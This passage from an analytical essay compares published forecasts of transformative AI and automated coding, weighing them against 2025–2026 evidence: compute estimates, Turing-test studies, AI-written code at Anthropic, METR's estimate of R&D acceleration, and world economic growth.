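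| Forecast | Year made | Target | Published date | Short gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Affordable compute for TAI | 2052 | 2053 | 2057 |
| Direct Approach | 2023 | Affordable compute for TAI | 2036 | 2037 | 2041 |
| Davidson | 2023 | All cognitive tasks | 2043 | 2043 | 2043 |
| Barnett | 2023 | Effect on the world | 2045 | 2044 | 2040 |
| Lifland and Jurkovic's model, Lifland's inputs | April 2025 | SC | 2028 | 2029 | 2033 |
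| Davidson's model, Crox's inputs | 2025 | All cognitive tasks | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| AI Futures Model | December 2025 | SC | 2032 | 2033 | 2037 |
| GATE | 2025 | All tasks, without robots | 2034 | 2034 | 2034 |

The number of years between the earliest and latest date in each group then changes as follows.

| Forecasts compared | Published | Short gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra in 2020 and Lifland in April 2025 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
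| The three from 2023 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| The four from 2025 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

Cotra's date and Lifland's are 24 years apart, and none of that gap comes from their different targets. Both forecasts are for something easier than the common target, so adjusting them to it moves both dates later by the same amount. Even if we adjusted only Lifland's date, by the full five years, the gap would still be 19 years.

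Faster growth in effective compute explains much more of the disagreement. Astral Codex Ten puts Cotra's compute requirement about twelve orders of magnitude above the AI of 2020. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it reaches that requirement in just under 12 years, in about 2032. This removes 20 of the 24 years of disagreement without changing her target or requirement.

The target matters more among the forecasts from 2023. Converting them to the same target cuts the nine-year spread by two years with the short gap and by six with the long one. The six-year reduction is sensitive to how long Barnett expected AI to take to affect the economy. If he expected ten years instead of five, his converted date would be 2035 and the spread would be eight years. Some of his delay also came from possible regulation and mistakes in the model, which a change of target shouldn't remove.

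The forecasts from 2025 don't fit the same pattern. The short gap narrows their spread from six years to five, but the long gap widens it to seven. The long gap brings Lifland's date to within a year of GATE's, which would suggest that their original six-year difference was almost entirely due to the target. But it also moves the AI Futures Model's date from two years after Crox's to seven years after. Their published dates were close because one was for an easier target.

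Someone who expects AI to go from automated coding to all cognitive tasks within a year can therefore compare the published dates almost directly. For someone who expects it to take five years, the comparison changes a lot, and the forecasts may be closer together or further apart than the published dates are.

Using the same gap for every forecast is also unrealistic, because an early SC and a fast takeoff may have the same causes. In the December model, better research taste alone can make each doubling of research speed take less than about 70% as long as the one before. This happens in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those where SC arrives in 2027. A short gap therefore fits Lifland's April date better than a long one.

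The April and December forecasts also differ in their expected time from SC to AI that can do all cognitive tasks. Adding each forecast's own gap to its SC date puts the later target at 2029 in the April forecast and about mid-2036 in the December one. The same team's two models are thus four years apart on SC and more than seven years apart on AI that can do all cognitive tasks.

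## What the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show about the order of the targets

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that any AI system fully meets any of the four main targets. Automated coding looks closest and much faster economic growth looks furthest away. The distance between them matters for the conversion to a common target, whose result depended on whether general ability follows automated coding after one year or five.

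### Training runs and the old thresholds

Leading AI companies mostly keep the size of their training runs secret, so any comparison with the older models has to rely on growth rates. GPT-3 used 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If growth continued for six and a half years at the rates Astral Codex Ten reports, the largest run would use about 4×10²⁶ FLOP and algorithms would be about 1,300 times as efficient. Together, these give 5×10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute with 2020 algorithms, an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The table converts this estimate to the base year each older model uses and compares it with that model's requirement.

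| Threshold | Requirement (FLOP) | Largest run, same base year (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI, lifetime anchor | 10²⁸ | 5×10²⁹ | Passed |
| TAI, short-horizon anchor | 10³¹ | 5×10²⁹ | 20 times too small |
| 20% of cognitive tasks, Davidson | 10³² | 5×10²⁹ | 200 times too small |
| All cognitive tasks, Davidson | 10³⁶ | 5×10²⁹ | 2 million times too small |
| Human-like text of 1,000 tokens, DeepMind's fit | 5×10²⁵ | 7×10²⁸ | Passed |
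| Human-like scientific paper, refit | 4×10²⁸ | 7×10²⁸ | Barely passed |
| Human-like scientific paper, DeepMind's fit | 4×10³⁰ | 7×10²⁸ | 60 times too small |
| First new automation in GATE | 3×10³⁰ | 3×10²⁷ | 1,000 times too small |

The lifetime anchor is the clearest case of developers passing a compute threshold without achieving transformative AI. This is weak evidence against Cotra's model as a whole, because she gave that anchor only 5% of the weight. She gave her short-horizon anchor 20%, and developers would reach its median compute estimate in a little over a year at the growth rate used here.

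Astral Codex Ten argues that Cotra's short-horizon anchor, with a horizon of seconds, is ruled out because AI can do most tasks that take people seconds and AGI hasn't followed. This seems to confuse METR's time horizon with Cotra's, which concerns feedback during training. A model that learned mainly by predicting the next word can complete tasks that take people hours. Training runs well above 10³¹ FLOP without TAI would be much better evidence against her short-horizon anchor.

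Some of the thresholds look too high. In Davidson's best-guess settings, AI can do none of the world's cognitive tasks at 10³⁰ FLOP, and investors notice its value at 5×10³⁰, but the boom in data centres began well below that. In GATE, new automation starts at the requirement in the table, or at about 10²⁸ FLOP if AI makes up for a smaller training run by working on each task for as long as the model allows. The largest training run is estimated to be below both figures, yet AI already does a lot of the coding at the companies that build it. Software engineers earn a small share of the world's pay, so automating their work hardly changes Davidson's percentage, but AI's early progress in coding suggests that a single scale of difficulty puts coding too late.

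The retrospective credits Cotra for assuming that progress would be smooth. It finds only one unexpected bend in the trend since 2020, around 2024, when developers began to let AI use more computation on each answer. It also repeats a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, who thought the model was overconfident because Cotra used single values for how fast compute prices would fall and algorithms would improve. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

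### Text that passes for a human's

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and an AI side by side and then say which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of young internet user, judges picked it as the person 73% of the time. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time. GPT-4.5 without those instructions was picked only 36% of the time.

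Judges who can't tell the AI from the human should pick the AI as the human half the time, so on Epoch AI's criterion 56% is a better result than 73%. The judges who faced GPT-4.5 had noticed some difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, which is the kind of mistake Sempere had suspected. An ideal judge would have learned to draw the opposite conclusion from the same clues.

The test was also much easier than Epoch AI's. Five minutes of chat produces at most a few hundred tokens, far fewer than the 21,000 in Epoch AI's default target. The AI had to pass for a stranger making small talk, and the judges had no special training.

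Peer review is a closer test of the research that Epoch AI cares about. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written entirely by its AI system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. One scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it. Sakana had picked the three papers from a larger number, and it judged that none of them was good enough for the main conference, which accepts a much smaller share of papers than workshops do.

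Reviewers also decide whether a paper is good, whereas Epoch AI's judge decides whether a human wrote it. A paper can meet either standard without meeting the other. If an AI regularly got papers into the best journals, that would therefore be strong evidence of research ability, but it wouldn't show that the scaling-law calculation had predicted anything correctly.

### Coding at the AI companies

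Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer at the company now adds eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The Automated Coder (AC) target concerns what AI could get done without the engineers, and Anthropic's engineers still choose the goals and review much of the work. Claude's 80% share of the code therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic is 80% of the way to AC. If Claude wrote every line but was useful only when someone directed it, its share would be 100% and Anthropic would still be far from AC.

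Uplift is a better measure, but estimates of it vary widely. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Taken literally, that would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI in exchange for employees who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this is very unlikely. In a May 2026 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) also gave the company's staff survey little weight, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

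Experiments have given much lower numbers. In METR's first, in early 2025, developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. Kokotajlo took his lower bound for uplift from a later one, in which returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though neither result clearly differed from zero. METR (2026) considers the later data unreliable because developers were reluctant to work without AI and pay had been cut from $150 an hour to $50.

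### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The estimate doesn't depend on timing developers or asking them how productive they feel. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

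The main evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio is 1.4 when models from all developers are included, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

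Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found an acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. That seems to be an earlier speed-up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Epoch AI dates its faster trend to early 2024, so METR's baseline period already includes it. Todd, writing before METR's report, thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress a lot.

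METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues convert the doubling and the 80% into a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI. Their figure fits a calculation in which the contributions multiply:

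2^0.8 × 2^0.2 ≈ 1.74 × 1.15 ≈ 2

AI contributes 1.74 and everything else contributes 1.15. With METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 for AI's contribution.

A speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from the same team, had estimated in August that progress was only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was less surprised because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier.

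METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The remaining evidence is mainly a benchmark index, and Anthropic's models are running out of room to improve on many of the benchmarks. The 80% deserves some trust because it is a judgement by people who saw the removed evidence, but outsiders can't derive it from what was published.

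### From faster progress to faster researchers

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR but had no part in the report and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

Researchers improve only the algorithms, while effective compute also depends on training compute, whose growth hasn't sped up. The algorithms must therefore improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. She puts the factor at 2.5 to 3, but uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

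Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so research that is 2 to 3 times faster needs 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra's very uncertain estimate of today's uplift, after several months of this faster pace, is about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

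Kokotajlo's formula started from an uplift of 2 in August and gave May 2028 for AC. Starting from 10 in November, it would give around April 2027, because the part of the uplift due to AI would have to double only about once more, and each doubling takes five months. The calculation is rough, since Cotra's figure covers all research work and Kokotajlo's covers coding.

It also assumes that AI which makes engineers 20 times as fast could replace them, and METR's interviews give some reason to doubt this. Anthropic's researchers described early signs that AI might soon contribute on its own to the most important parts of model training, but METR found that it could not yet do so in a highly significant way. AI could make engineers many times as fast without being able to replace them if people still did a small but essential part of the work.

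METR's result also changes the comparison with the older thresholds. Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old rate, making nearly two years' worth of progress in one. If its models were on trend in October 2025 and its index tracks effective compute, the extra year of progress multiplies the estimate by about ten, from 5×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ FLOP. That is half of Cotra's short-horizon median, and roughly the level at which AI can do 6% of cognitive tasks in Davidson's model.

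### Cognitive work that is hard to check

AI's abilities in 2026 vary widely, even within AI research. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

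In another experiment, Anthropic gave teams of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer well to full-sized models.

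AI systems are still weak at choosing what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course, and asked its models for a better next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the result shows improvement over time but doesn't mean that Claude has better research taste than its users.

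Greenblatt found a similar pattern outside Anthropic. In the Redwood Research post on software tasks, AI did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each of two very large programming projects, because it could write tests and keep fixing whatever failed. On a hard AI research task, it made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress. It was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and it spent most of its time on small adjustments.

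Greenblatt estimates that AI's time horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from an AI company's own work, the estimate is a half to a third as long as on METR's. So the same AI may have time horizons that differ by a factor of 40 to 60 on software alone. Law and management, where checking an answer can take months, could easily widen the range. This variation is a problem for models that put all cognitive work on one scale.

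### Economic growth

World output is still growing by about 3% a year, as it was when Cotra wrote her report. Her definition of transformative AI requires growth of about 32% a year. In a $100 trillion economy, the difference would be $29 trillion in the first year, roughly the size of the American economy. Even the easier survey definition requires 15% growth in a single year, five times the current rate.

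Growth figures can't test Cotra's forecast of when training will become affordable, but they show that AI can become much more capable without much effect on the economy. Engineers at one leading AI company may be working several times as fast as in 2024, yet world economic growth has hardly changed. Anthropic says today's models are still early in their spread through the economy.

### Whether the other milestones follow quickly

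Cotra and AI 2027 predict that the gaps will be short because better AI speeds up the research that improves it further. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. On this view, AI's current weakness at law or management matters little, since automated researchers would soon learn how to fix it.

Davidson (2026) is more cautious in *Updates from METR report*, which describes the feedback as a loop with three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. METR's findings made Davidson much more confident in the first link and a little more confident in the third.

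A shortage of compute for experiments would show up in the second link, where the evidence changed Davidson's mind only slightly. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless without extra compute. The speed-up doesn't test the view Davidson finds more plausible, that limited compute would stop progress from accelerating beyond several times today's pace. Davidson now expects AI research to be automated much sooner, but thinks an intelligence explosion afterwards "could still go either way".

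Erdil and Barnett doubt that successfully automating research would transform the economy. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they estimated that research and development accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, while about half came from giving workers more equipment and other capital. They therefore expected most of AI's economic effect to come from doing ordinary jobs, which requires companies to adopt it and, for physical work, someone to build the machines. They also argued that a researcher's job requires so many different abilities that AI would do much of other people's work before it could do all of a researcher's.

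That last prediction looks worse after 2026. AI has gone much further in speeding up AI research than in replacing workers elsewhere, which is the order AI 2027 predicted. But Erdil and Barnett were writing about full automation, and many other jobs also need the abilities that AI still lacks at Anthropic, such as choosing goals and judging results. If those abilities take a long time to develop, AI may spread through ordinary work while people are still directing AI research.

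Their point about growth holds up better, because METR's report doesn't cover adoption, factories or robots. The report also doesn't settle Tadepalli's objection about the data needed from other professions. If the next models improve as quickly on work that is hard to check as they do on code, that would be an early sign that the gap between automated AI research and general expertise is probably short, whatever happens to growth.

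The order matters to people who worry about losing control of AI. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until AI takes over AI research, the time until it has some impact on the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A long wait for economic growth would be little comfort if people lost the ability to change the outcome before that growth arrived.
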